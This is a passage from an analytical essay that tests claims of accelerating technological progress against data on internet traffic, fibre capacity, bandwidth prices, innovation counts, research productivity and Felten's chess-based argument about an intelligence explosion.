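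The share of people online fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent fairly well. According to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), the share was 15 percent in 2005 and passed 25 percent in 2009 and 50 percent in 2019. On such a curve, the ratio of people online to people offline grows exponentially. That ratio was 0.18 in 2005, 0.33 in 2009, 1 in 2019 and 3.2 in 2026, so it doubled about every five years. Growth in the number of users has fallen to about 3 percent a year.

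Machines can outnumber people, so the limit on their number is higher and harder to estimate. But each machine costs money to make and electricity to run, so their number must level off too unless those costs fall indefinitely. The steep rise in hosts in the 1990s was therefore never good evidence of lasting exponential growth, though this does not count against claim 1, which concerns the capability of information technology.

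### The myth of doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s many people believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. The chief executive of Level 3, which owned fibre networks, used the claim to argue that the United States could not lay fibre fast enough. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission repeated it in a book. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days is most closely associated with the network company UUNet and its owner, WorldCom. Andrew Odlyzko discussed their role with industry veterans in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010).

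Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, had been disputing the claim for years. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year, much faster than traffic on telephone networks but far below the popular figure. Odlyzko then used simple arithmetic in *Internet growth* to show that the popular figure was impossible.

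Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six years. At the end of 1994, the Internet's main network, which the US government still paid for and measured well, carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have brought traffic to some 250 million terabytes a month six years later. Split among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best and were on for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance lines, was about 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the myth of three-month doubling implied.

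The claim had a basis in fact. Traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, as the Web spread and commercial companies took over the network, but people kept quoting that rate for years after it had ended.

Odlyzko's own figure was only approximate. Most network companies kept their traffic secret, so he relied on indirect evidence, and he used "doubling" for any growth between 70 and 150 percent a year. Over ten years, traffic would grow 200-fold at the lower rate and 9,500-fold at the higher. But the traffic data that some networks did publish are consistent with his figure. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, traffic grew by 88 percent a year from 1996 to early 2001. On ESnet, the research network of the US Department of Energy, it grew from 0.079 terabytes in June 1990 to 2,670 in June 2007, which Odlyzko calculates as 85 percent a year.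 ESnet's traffic grew by 80 percent a year up to 1998 and 89 percent afterwards, so growth was close to exponential throughout this series, the longest reliable one he had.

The Swiss link also shows why traffic is a poor measure of technical progress. Its managers tripled its capacity at the end of 1998, when it was badly congested, and later increased it much further. Traffic grew faster for a short time after the first upgrade, then returned to its usual pace. Over the whole period, capacity grew by 165 percent a year, almost twice as fast as traffic. Odlyzko concluded that traffic growth depends on how quickly people change their habits as well as on what engineers can build.

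Kurzweil used Odlyzko's data rather than the myth, according to the source note for his 2005 chart, *Internet Data Traffic, Bytes per Year*. The chart therefore shows traffic doubling about once a year, except during the mid-1990s burst, and it ends in 2004.

### How traffic growth slowed

Odlyzko had proposed yearly doubling as a new Moore's law for data traffic, but it did not last. His later project at the University of Minnesota, quoted on Memex, found that American growth had fallen to between 50 and 60 percent a year. South Korean traffic went through its own period of doubling every 100 days around 2000, when the country introduced broadband, and then doubled yearly for several years. In *Threats to the Internet*, Odlyzko suggested that too little traffic might be a greater danger to the industry than the flood journalists were predicting. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet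 Traffic* (2017) described a "long decline" in the growth rate, despite huge potential sources of new demand.

The research firm TeleGeography has measured the capacity of international Internet links since before 2008. The table combines its capacity figures with traffic figures. The last column gives the increase each rate would produce over ten years.

| Period | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over ten years |
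|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | US backbone traffic | about 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 2008 | International capacity | 68% | 1.3 years | 179 times |
| 2012 | International capacity | 40% | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| 2022 | International capacity | 28% | 2.8 years | 12 times |
| 2026 | International capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 8 times |
| 2020–2025 | All fixed and mobile traffic | 19% | 4 years | 6 times |
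| 2026, third quarter | Mobile traffic | 22% | 3.5 years | 7 times |

The capacity figures for 2008 and 2012 come from Cablefax's *bad news good news for global internet capacity*, and the one for 2022 from Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*. For 2026, Brodsky's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026) reports that traffic on the same links has grown almost exactly as fast as capacity since 2022. The row for all traffic uses International Telecommunication Union data as reported in Awesome Capital's *Global Internet Traffic Has Doubled Since 2020* (2026).

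Traffic that grows 100 percent a year increases by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in a decade, while traffic that grows 20 percent a year increases by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6. Both rates are exponential and appear as straight lines on a logarithmic axis, but a planner in 2000 who built for the first and got the second would have had about 165 times the capacity needed in 2010.

TeleGeography's capacity series leaves out the private networks of companies such as Google and Meta, which now carry most international data. Including them raises the growth rate, but growth still slows. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) puts growth in all used international bandwidth at 45 percent in 2020 and 29 percent in 2024, and its *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts growth of 24 percent a year up to 2035. Companies also keep copies of popular films close to viewers, which reduces long-distance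 traffic without reducing what people watch. Figures for all traffic avoid that problem and show even slower growth.

Mobile traffic growth slowed later, because smartphones spread later. *Mobile data traffic* (2025), from the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, shows growth falling from nearly 100 percent in 2018 to between 20 and 25 percent in 2024. Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026) shows that the growth rate has risen slightly since early 2025. But Ericsson (2026) expects traffic to grow only 2.4-fold by the end of 2032, or about 16 percent a year.

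Video explains much of the slowdown. It makes up more than three quarters of mobile traffic, and people have limited time to watch it. A high-resolution film needs about 15 megabits per second. If all 8.3 billion people watched four hours of video at that rate every day, total traffic would be about nine times the 2025 level. Traffic growing 20 percent a year would reach that level in twelve years. Sharper pictures would raise this limit, though beyond a certain point viewers can't see the difference.

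Machines that exchange data with one another have no such limit, so artificial intelligence could in principle make traffic grow faster again. Ericsson found that generative AI's share of mobile data on one operator's network rose from 0.06 to 0.31 percent in 18 months. If the share kept growing fivefold every 18 months, it would reach 39 percent in another four and a half years. However, Ericsson warns against applying its finding to other operators, and the companies that Brodsky interviewed had not seen a surge.

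### Faster lines

Line speeds are better evidence about technology than traffic is, because they don't depend on viewing habits. The US government's backbone ran at 56 kilobits per second in 1986, and the fastest commercial lines reached 10 gigabits in about 2000. That is a doubling every ten months, which justified Kurzweil's enthusiasm in 2001. Progress on single channels has been far slower since then. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that most large customers now buy connections of 100 gigabits and a growing number buy 400. An increase from 10 to 400 gigabits in 26 years is a doubling every five years.

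Engineers made up some of the difference by sending many colours of light through the same fibre, each as a separate channel, much as chip designers turned to parallel processors when clock speeds stalled. But a fibre has a limit of its own. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel can carry at most

*B* × log₂(1 + *S*)

bits per second, where *B* is the range of frequencies it uses and *S* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The light that standard amplifiers can boost covers about 5 terahertz, and each fibre carries two independent polarisations of it. With a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the limit is

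2 × 5 × log₂(101) = 67 terabits per second.

Doubling the power raises this to only 77 terabits, because *S* is inside a logarithm. Strong light also distorts itself in glass, so capacity falls beyond a certain power. Commercial systems already reach roughly half of such limits. Further growth has to come from other frequencies, which need new amplifiers, or from more fibres and more cores per fibre.

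Laboratory records show the same slowdown. Researchers first sent one terabit per second through a fibre in 1996 and about 11 terabits in 2001, a doubling every year and a half. In 2024 a team at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology set the record for a standard fibre at 402 terabits, using more than seven times the usual range of frequencies. Between 2001 and 2024 the record doubled about every four and a half years. Fibres with many cores have carried more than a thousand terabits, and they may become the next paradigm in Kurzweil's sense. But they amount to several fibres in one piece of glass, so they lower the price of a bit only if making and connecting them costs less than using separate fibres.

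Delay can hardly fall any further. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal from London to New York and back takes at least 56 milliseconds, and the fastest cables are already within about 10% of that minimum.

Kurzweil gave a precise rate only for wireless. He wrote in 2001 that its power was doubling every 10 to 11 months, but he didn't define "power". At that rate, it would have grown about 400-million-fold by 2026, taking Wi-Fi from 11 megabits per second to 4,400 terabits per second, eleven times the record for a standard optical fibre. The latest Wi-Fi standard in wide use has a theoretical maximum of 46 gigabits per second. Speed has therefore doubled about every two years, and it falls short of the forecast by a factor of almost 100,000. Measuring speed per dollar would not make up the shortfall, because Wi-Fi routers were never expensive enough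 for their price to fall that far.

Martin Cooper, who led the team that built the first handheld mobile phone, estimated that the number of conversations radio can carry at once in a given area had doubled every 30 months for about a century. He broke down a millionfold gain since the middle of the twentieth century into a factor of 25 from using more of the radio spectrum, a factor of 25 from dividing the spectrum up and encoding signals better, and a factor of 1,600 from smaller cells. Splitting one cell into many, each with its own transmitter, lets distant users share the same frequency. Most of the gain therefore came from building more equipment rather than from improving each piece.

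Home connection speeds have kept up their growth best. The web designer Jakob Nielsen proposed in 1998 that the speed available to a demanding home user grows by 50 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. He started from the 300-bit-per-second modem he used in 1984. Forty-two years of growth at that rate gives 7.5 gigabits per second in 2026, and several companies in the United States and Europe now sell home connections of 5 to 10 gigabits per second. Meijer's *A Model for Internet Traffic Growth* also finds a doubling time of 1.7 years for connection speeds, after slower growth in earlier decades. Nielsen's law is strong evidence for claim 1, and its constant rate counts against claim 2 for this period. However, it describes the best service on sale, and most households buy something slower.

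### What it costs to carry a bit

Small networks pay larger ones for transit, which is a connection to the whole Internet, at a monthly price per megabit per second. DrPeering's *The Internet Transit market and the gravitational pull to $0/Mbps* (2010) gives American prices collected informally at industry meetings. They fell from $1,200 in 1998 to $5 in 2010, an average of about 37 percent a year, or by half every 18 months. (The article's own average of 61 percent a year doesn't match its figures.) Prices fell every year, even though people in the industry told the author each year that they could not fall further.

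The steepest price falls in the early years came mainly from overbuilding rather than engineering. Companies that believed traffic was doubling every 100 days had laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Prices dropped by 40 to 50 percent a year from 2001 to 2003, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. As in the memory glut of 2008, investors' losses account for part of what looks like technical progress.

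The decline in prices has slowed since 2010. Boudreau puts the typical price of a 400-gigabit connection in major American and European cities at $0.08 per megabit in 2026, which implies that prices have halved every 2.7 years since 2010. Across a wider set of cities, prices for 100-gigabit connections fell 17 percent a year between 2023 and 2026, a rate that would halve them every 3.7 years. In the most competitive markets, such as London and New York, they fell by only 11 to 13 percent.

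A connection of one megabit per second, used continuously, carries about 329 gigabytes in a month. Transit for a gigabyte therefore cost at least $3.65 in 1998 and about 0.02 cents in 2026. Actual costs per gigabyte are higher because nobody fills a connection all the time, but the price still fell 15,000-fold, which strongly supports claim 1.

Very little of the fall in the cost of carrying a bit has reached household bills. A home that downloads 500 gigabytes a month uses about 12 cents' worth of transit, while its subscription costs tens of dollars. Free State Foundation's *USTelecom's 2026 Broadband Pricing Report Sings a Familiar Refrain* (2026) describes an industry index in which the price of the most popular American plans fell 6 percent after inflation. A Benton Institute report, summarised by Telecompetitor, found that the price of fibre plans had risen 12.8 percent and that cable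 prices had not changed. The two findings are compatible because they cover different plans and only the first allows for inflation. Most of the bill pays for digging trenches, sending out technicians and answering the telephone, which better lasers do not make cheaper. Customers have mainly gained faster connections for roughly the same monthly bill.

The International Telecommunication Union puts the worldwide median price of a basic mobile data plan at 1.2 percent of average income, and that of a fixed connection at 2.3 percent. In the least developed countries, the mobile figure is 6.1 percent, despite decades of falling transmission costs.

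Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates because people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. This may be happening with undersea cables. TeleGeography expects more than $14 billion worth of new cables to enter service between 2025 and 2027, or about $4.7 billion a year, up from an average of just over $2 billion a year in the previous nine years. So far, bandwidth has grown more slowly as spending has risen, though most of these cables are too new to have had much effect.

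### The world's information capacity

Traffic and prices cover only part of how people store and exchange information. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) tried to measure all of it in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They covered 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, letters, telephones, television and computers. They estimated how many devices of each kind existed and how much information each device could hold or process. For communication, they counted the information people actually sent or received.

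The amount of information in a byte depends on compression, because better compression fits the same film into fewer bytes. Hilbert and López therefore converted everything into the number of bytes it would take up with the best compression available in 2007. Without this step, an improvement in compression would look like a fall in the amount of information.

| Capacity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
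|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years |

These figures contradict Kurzweil's statement that communications grew more explosively than computing, at least for the world as a whole. They are compatible with Odlyzko's statement that Internet traffic was doubling every year for part of the period, even though all two-way communication grew by only 28 percent, because the Internet started out tiny compared with the telephone network. If the Internet carries 5 units of data and telephones carry 95, and they grow by 100 and 10 percent a year, the total rises by 14.5 percent in the first year, from 100 to 114.5. After five years the Internet carries slightly more than telephones do, and the total is growing by more than 50 percent a year.

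Growth in the total has accelerated sharply here, although neither part's growth has. Any sum of exponentials with different rates behaves this way, because the fastest one gradually comes to make up most of the total. This may also explain the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found, at least in series that combine several technologies, since a faster-growing technology may have replaced a slower one. The acceleration stops once the faster one has replaced the slower.

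The estimates have large margins of error, because nobody recorded how many cassettes people in every country owned or how long they spent on the telephone. The totals also combine better devices with more devices, so they measure how much equipment the world had, not how fast it was improving. But the gaps between the four growth rates are too wide for such errors to explain. Over 21 years, a total grows 15,000-fold at 58 percent a year but only about 3.4-fold at 6 percent.

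### How much is a larger network worth?

An advocate could reply that users and bytes are the wrong things to count, because a network becomes more useful as it grows. Robert Metcalfe observed around 1980 that *n* machines can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a number roughly proportional to *n*². He used this to persuade customers to buy more of his Ethernet cards, arguing that a network's cost rises in proportion to *n*, so above some critical size its value must exceed its cost.

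In *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006), Bob Briscoe, Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that this treats every connection as equally valuable. Most people communicate often with a few others and never with almost all the rest. If the most valuable contact is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the network is worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n*

to each user, and *n* ln *n* in total. This is the term that Kurzweil adopted for his equations.

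They supported their rule with evidence of how networks decide whether to connect to each other. Suppose one network has a million users and another has 100,000. Under Metcalfe's rule each gains a million times 100,000, so both should want to connect and neither should pay. Under the *n* ln *n* rule the large network gains 1,000,000 × ln 1.1, or about 95,000, and the small one gains 100,000 × ln 11, or about 240,000. In practice large networks have often refused to connect with small ones or charged them for it, and the transit market exists because of such payments. This is good evidence against *n*², although a large network might also refuse in order to weaken a competitor.

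Metcalfe answered in 2013 with data from Facebook, whose revenue over the previous decade fitted the square of its user count. A later study by Chinese researchers found the same relationship for Facebook and Tencent. But revenue measures what advertisers pay, not what the network is worth to its users. Facebook also learned to sell more advertising per user during those years, which would make revenue rise faster than the number of users even if the network effect were weak.

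The choice between the two rules matters much to the singularity narrative only if the network's value speeds up the growth of knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed. Without that feedback, if the number of users *n* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then *n*² grows at 2*g* and *n* ln *n* only slightly faster than *g*. Both are exponential or very close to it, so neither rule produces a growth rate that keeps rising. With the feedback, only the *n*² rule leads to infinity at a finite date.

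But the number of people online is approaching its limit. If the remaining 2 billion people joined, the value of the Internet would rise by about 74 percent under Metcalfe's rule and 33 percent under the other rule. That increase could happen only once, so people joining the Internet can no longer produce the acceleration in Kurzweil's equations.

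## Comparing inventions, lifetimes and research effort

The price of a calculation or a stored bit is evidence only about information technology. Testing claim 3, that acceleration spreads to technology in general and to daily life, requires a wider comparison. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann based one on his own family.

### Nordmann's grandmother

Nordmann, born in 1956, argued in 2008 that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, plastics, nuclear power, electronics and the computer, along with most vaccines and all antibiotics. As a sign of their importance, Nordmann noted that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years.

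For his own lifetime, he listed mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill, and he did not think reproductive medicine was developing any faster than before. People had walked on the Moon, but little had come of it. Biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life, and cancer and stroke still killed almost as many people as ever.

Nordmann also denied that the chart of productivity, which turns sharply upwards around 1750, measured technology. He attributed the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour. This is the weakest part of his case, because output could hardly have grown so much without steam engines and electricity.

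The comparison isn't quite fair either. It sets about eighty years of his grandmother's life against 52 of his own, and it counts the computer toward her lifetime, although most of its effects came in his.

The conclusion one draws from his one statistic depends on how one measures progress. In Germany, about 230 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in the 1880s. The figure was about 34 in West Germany in 1960, and it is about 3 in Germany today. The rate fell 85 percent in the first period and 91 percent in the second, so by proportion the later period did at least as well. But the first fall meant 196 fewer deaths per 1,000 babies, and the second meant 31 fewer. Nordmann was asking how much technology had changed people's lives, so the number of lives saved is the better measure.

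### A burst that happened once

The American economist Robert Gordon made a similar case on a larger scale in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because its main changes could happen only once. Once a house is connected to electricity, gas, water, sewers and the telephone, later progress can only improve those connections. He argued that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing.

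Gordon had earlier asked his audiences whether they would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have everything invented in the following decade but give up running water and toilets. Most people choose the first option. But the question compares ten years of invention with plumbing, which took centuries to develop. The answers show that people value plumbing, but not whether invention was slower in the 2000s than in any other decade.

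Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian historian of energy, puts the peak earlier. *Has technological progress stalled*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, sets out the case that advances made between 1867 and 1914 transformed travel, communication, materials and the supply of energy. According to a review in American Affairs, Smil regards today's slower pace as a return to normal after the discovery of the basics of physics, chemistry and biology gave technology a single great boost. The reviewer says Smil believes in a singularity but thinks we have already passed it.

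The long-run figures fit Smil's timing. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that human population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, and that most measures of output accelerated in the same way. He added that economic growth has been roughly exponential since 1950, so the earlier acceleration has paused. Christiano thought that growth of 10 percent a year or more might still come.

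Transport is the clearest example of a technology that improved quickly and then stopped. The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 48 kilometres per hour in 1903. In 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird, reached 3,530, so the top speed had doubled about every twelve years. The 1976 record for jet aircraft still stands. Had the earlier pace continued, the record would now be about 67,000 kilometres per hour, far more than a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth. The fastest airline travel has become slower, since Concorde flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours until 2003, and the trip now takes more than seven.

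Defenders of progress answer that satellites took over the Blackbird's work and that too few passengers would pay for Concorde. Both points are true, but they show that a trend can end because customers have no use for more, long before engineers reach a physical limit. Defenders also point out that travel has become safer. American road deaths fell from about 5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1960 to about 1.2 in 2024. That is a large improvement, but the rate took about thirty years to halve.

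### What advocates reply

Any list of inventions depends on who draws it up. One reader of Nordmann's article agreed with him at first, but then listed dozens of things that had changed since 1957, including cash machines, satellite navigation, body scanners, pacemakers and container shipping. Another remarked that the article's illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the advocates' own lists, because nobody has a neutral way to weigh one invention against another, such as cash machines against antibiotics.

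Another reply is that the effects of inventions arrive late. The Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* grants Nordmann's main observation and says that a middle-class American family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today. It blames public opposition to visible technologies such as nuclear power for this lack of change, and argues that science kept advancing out of public view. On this view, unused knowledge has built up and could produce huge changes almost overnight if attitudes shifted.

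That could happen, but delay alone isn't enough to defend the claim of acceleration. Electric light also took almost half a century to get from Edison's laboratory to most American homes. If delays have always been about this long, they affect both lifetimes equally and don't change the comparison. The advocates' argument works only if delays are getting longer, but Kurzweil argued in 2005 that they were getting shorter. By his count, the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans and the Web took seven.

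The most common reply is that the law of accelerating returns applies chiefly to information technology, so stagnant aircraft speeds don't count against it. This is a defense of claim 1, but taken literally it means giving up claim 3. It also leaves Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress without support, because he meant progress in general.

Kurzweil avoids that result by arguing that other fields turn into information technologies and then progress at the same speed. Genetics is his best example. The Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, and *Below the Surface* (2026) puts the price of sequencing a genome for research today at under $500, a drop of more than five-million-fold. But drug development did not speed up as sequencing got cheaper, and the number of new drugs per billion dollars had been falling for decades. Nordmann had warned of this, writing that a chip that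 takes more measurements from a drop of blood is of little use until biologists know what the measurements mean, and that doctors already had more data than they could use.

His other example has held up less well. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts expected the method to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this fantasy, because sending each bit took so much concentration. In 2023 a team at Stanford used electrodes implanted in a paralysed woman's brain to decode the words she was trying to say at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts' date was too early, but the record rose about sixty-fold between 2006 and 2023, and the implants avoided the obstacle that Nordmann considered critical.

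Acceleration therefore spreads to tasks that consist mostly of processing signals, but there is only weak evidence that it spreads to fields that also need clinical trials, construction or new theory.

### Counting innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, tried to measure the rate of innovation per person in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005). He took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. He reasoned that the rate should rise exponentially if technology had no limit, because people would have ever more to build on, but follow a bell curve if it had one.

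He found a bell curve that peaked in 1873. He calculated from its shape that the world had reached 85 percent of the technology that would ever be worth developing, and would reach 95 percent by 2038. He also counted patents granted to Americans per head of the US population, which peaked in 1916.

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations in total than the nineteenth. The table shows how much his result depends on dividing by population. It uses the equation he fitted to his data, with rounded population figures.

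| Year | World population | Innovations per billion people per year | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 billion | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 billion | 5 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8 billion | 3 | 23 |

For 2024, the equation gives a rate of innovation per person about equal to the highest reached in the Dark Ages, but slightly more innovations in total than in 1873. People living through a period experience the total, which doubled between 1873 and 1980. The rate per person measures how hard it is to invent things, but dividing by world population measures this poorly, because most of the people added since 1873 had little chance to become inventors.

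Critics mostly attacked the list. Kurzweil called it arbitrary in an article by Adler (2005), *Entering a dark age of innovation*, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, argued that much progress now happens "under the hood", for example in the computing used to design and make a car. Huebner answered that if historians of technology don't notice something, it is probably minor.

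Kurzweil's complaint is fair but awkward for him, since he had used fifteen lists of the same kind to argue that milestones were coming faster. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's figures correlate strongly (0.865) with a separate list by the political scientist Charles Murray, so the decline is unlikely to result from the quirks of one book. All such books could still undercount recent innovations, because historians need time to recognise what was important. Huebner thought his source was biased towards recent events instead. It listed 37 separate events involving space shuttle flights, which suggests that it included minor recent events too readily.

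The forecast based on patent counts has done worse. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reported Smart's point that newer data already put patents per head at 95 percent of the old peak. By 2019 Americans were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, whereas Huebner's chart peaks below 400. This refutes the predicted decline in patenting, but it is weak evidence that invention has revived, because changes in the law and in company strategy also affect how many patents people apply for.

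### Counting papers

Scientific papers show the same problem in an extreme form. Researchers post papers on the server arXiv, often before journal review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The doubling time fell from about seven and a half years to two. On a chart, this looks like the superexponential growth that claim 2 predicts.

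But AI tools have made papers much easier to write, and there is no sign that discoveries doubled too. The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv's volunteer moderators see more and more "thin" papers on narrow topics, as well as single studies that authors have split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submits many of the poor papers. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

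Some of the extra papers are surely good, and AI may have sped up the research behind them. But the total isn't enough to tell how many, because papers became easier to produce as their number rose.

Even counts of papers can be wrong. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), the mathematician Peter Woit counted 659 papers in theoretical high-energy physics in January 2025 and 1,137 a year later. A reader pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. By date of first submission, the number rose only from 544 to 617.

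Before AI tools spread, the number of papers grew mostly because the number of scientists did. *Below the Surface* cites a 2016 study which found that, after adjusting for the rising number of co-authors, the number of papers per scientist had mostly declined.

### Eighteen times the researchers

A better test compares what research achieves with what it costs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as

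research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For Moore's law, the economists used the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of 35 percent a year, and they treated this rate as constant since 1971. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of it went on semiconductors. They then divided this spending by the average pay of male graduates. If spending triples while pay doubles, the industry can afford 1.5 times as many researchers.

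By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending one counts.

| Spending counted | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of chip research | 8-fold | 14.5 years |
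| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years |
| Broad definition | 26-fold | 9.1 years |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 5.1 years |

The Intel figure is misleading, because Intel was a tiny new company in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. But even the lowest estimate is a large fall, and the economists found that research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year in work on crop yields, cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

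This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources people devote to computing. With 18 times the effort, the doubling time of chip density should have shrunk from two years to about 40 days.

In the diminishing-returns model described earlier, the figures imply that each doubling of density took about 14 percent more effort than the one before (a *β* of 0.19). A *β* this low would not by itself stop Good's loop, in which machines do the research, from accelerating.

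Later work has mostly supported the main result. The version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 has the same 18-fold figure, and a study of companies in China and Germany found similar declines. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reviews the controversy that followed. *Below the Surface* accepts the numbers but adds that in chips it is hard to separate an approaching physical limit from the rising effort needed for each new idea. This matters for forecasts because a new technology might escape the physical limits of silicon but would not necessarily make new ideas easier to find.

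The most serious challenge concerns how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count an idea as whatever raises performance by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If one instead counts the transistors added each year, and assumes a doubling every two years, that number grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, then rose about 165,000-fold. Anyone who cares about absolute gains may prefer this definition, but Kurzweil can't use it as a defence, because his law is about percentage growth.

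### Exponential inputs, linear gains

On the CITP blog, Felten offered an explanation for why daily life changed slowly while computers improved so fast. He observed that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold in fifty years without making anyone ten billion times happier. People value health and comfort, not calculations, and each further doubling of computing power improves their health and comfort by less. ITIF (2013) likewise describes the link between processing power and economic value as far from linear, since extra power adds almost nothing at some points and a great deal at others.

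Felten took his numbers from chess, where Elo ratings measure players' strength. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent. The best programs gained about 50 points a year for more than thirty years, in almost a straight line, although their hardware and algorithms were improving exponentially.

He then applied this to Good's argument. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, *I*. Then

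d*I*/d*t* = log *I*

and intelligence after time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. There would be no explosion. Felten did not claim to know that design works this way, only that it is plausible, and that advocates have to show otherwise.

Readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, or an exponential into a straight line. He defended Elo as the natural choice because chess organisations adopted it long before the debate about AI and use it to divide human players into classes of equal width. Another reader replied that one can only rank players by strength, so any numerical rating is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this might be right for chess, but said that many other tasks have a clear measure, such as the share of images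 a program mislabels.

Error rates don't settle the matter, however, because a small gain in accuracy can decide whether a program is useful at all. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a program that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy at each step goes from finishing 37 percent of jobs to 90 percent, though its accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point.

There is a deeper problem with Felten's equation. It assumes that a designer of a given skill adds a fixed *amount* to the next machine's intelligence. Chip designers have historically added a fixed *percentage*. If designers' skill still rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, but they improve each machine by a percentage, the equation becomes

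d*I*/d*t* = *I* log *I*

which is Kurzweil's double exponential. Diminishing returns of the kind found in chess are therefore compatible with almost linear growth and with explosive growth, depending on an assumption that chess ratings cannot test.

Felten also expected chess ratings to level off, on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A program that errs on 1 percent of its moves plays about half of its fifty-move games without a mistake. It would score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, so its rating would be no more than about 200 points lower. Research by Ken Regan suggested a ceiling of about 3,600 points, and the best programs of 2018 were already at 3,400 to 3,500. Most practical problems, including the design of better machines, have no known ceiling so close to current performance.

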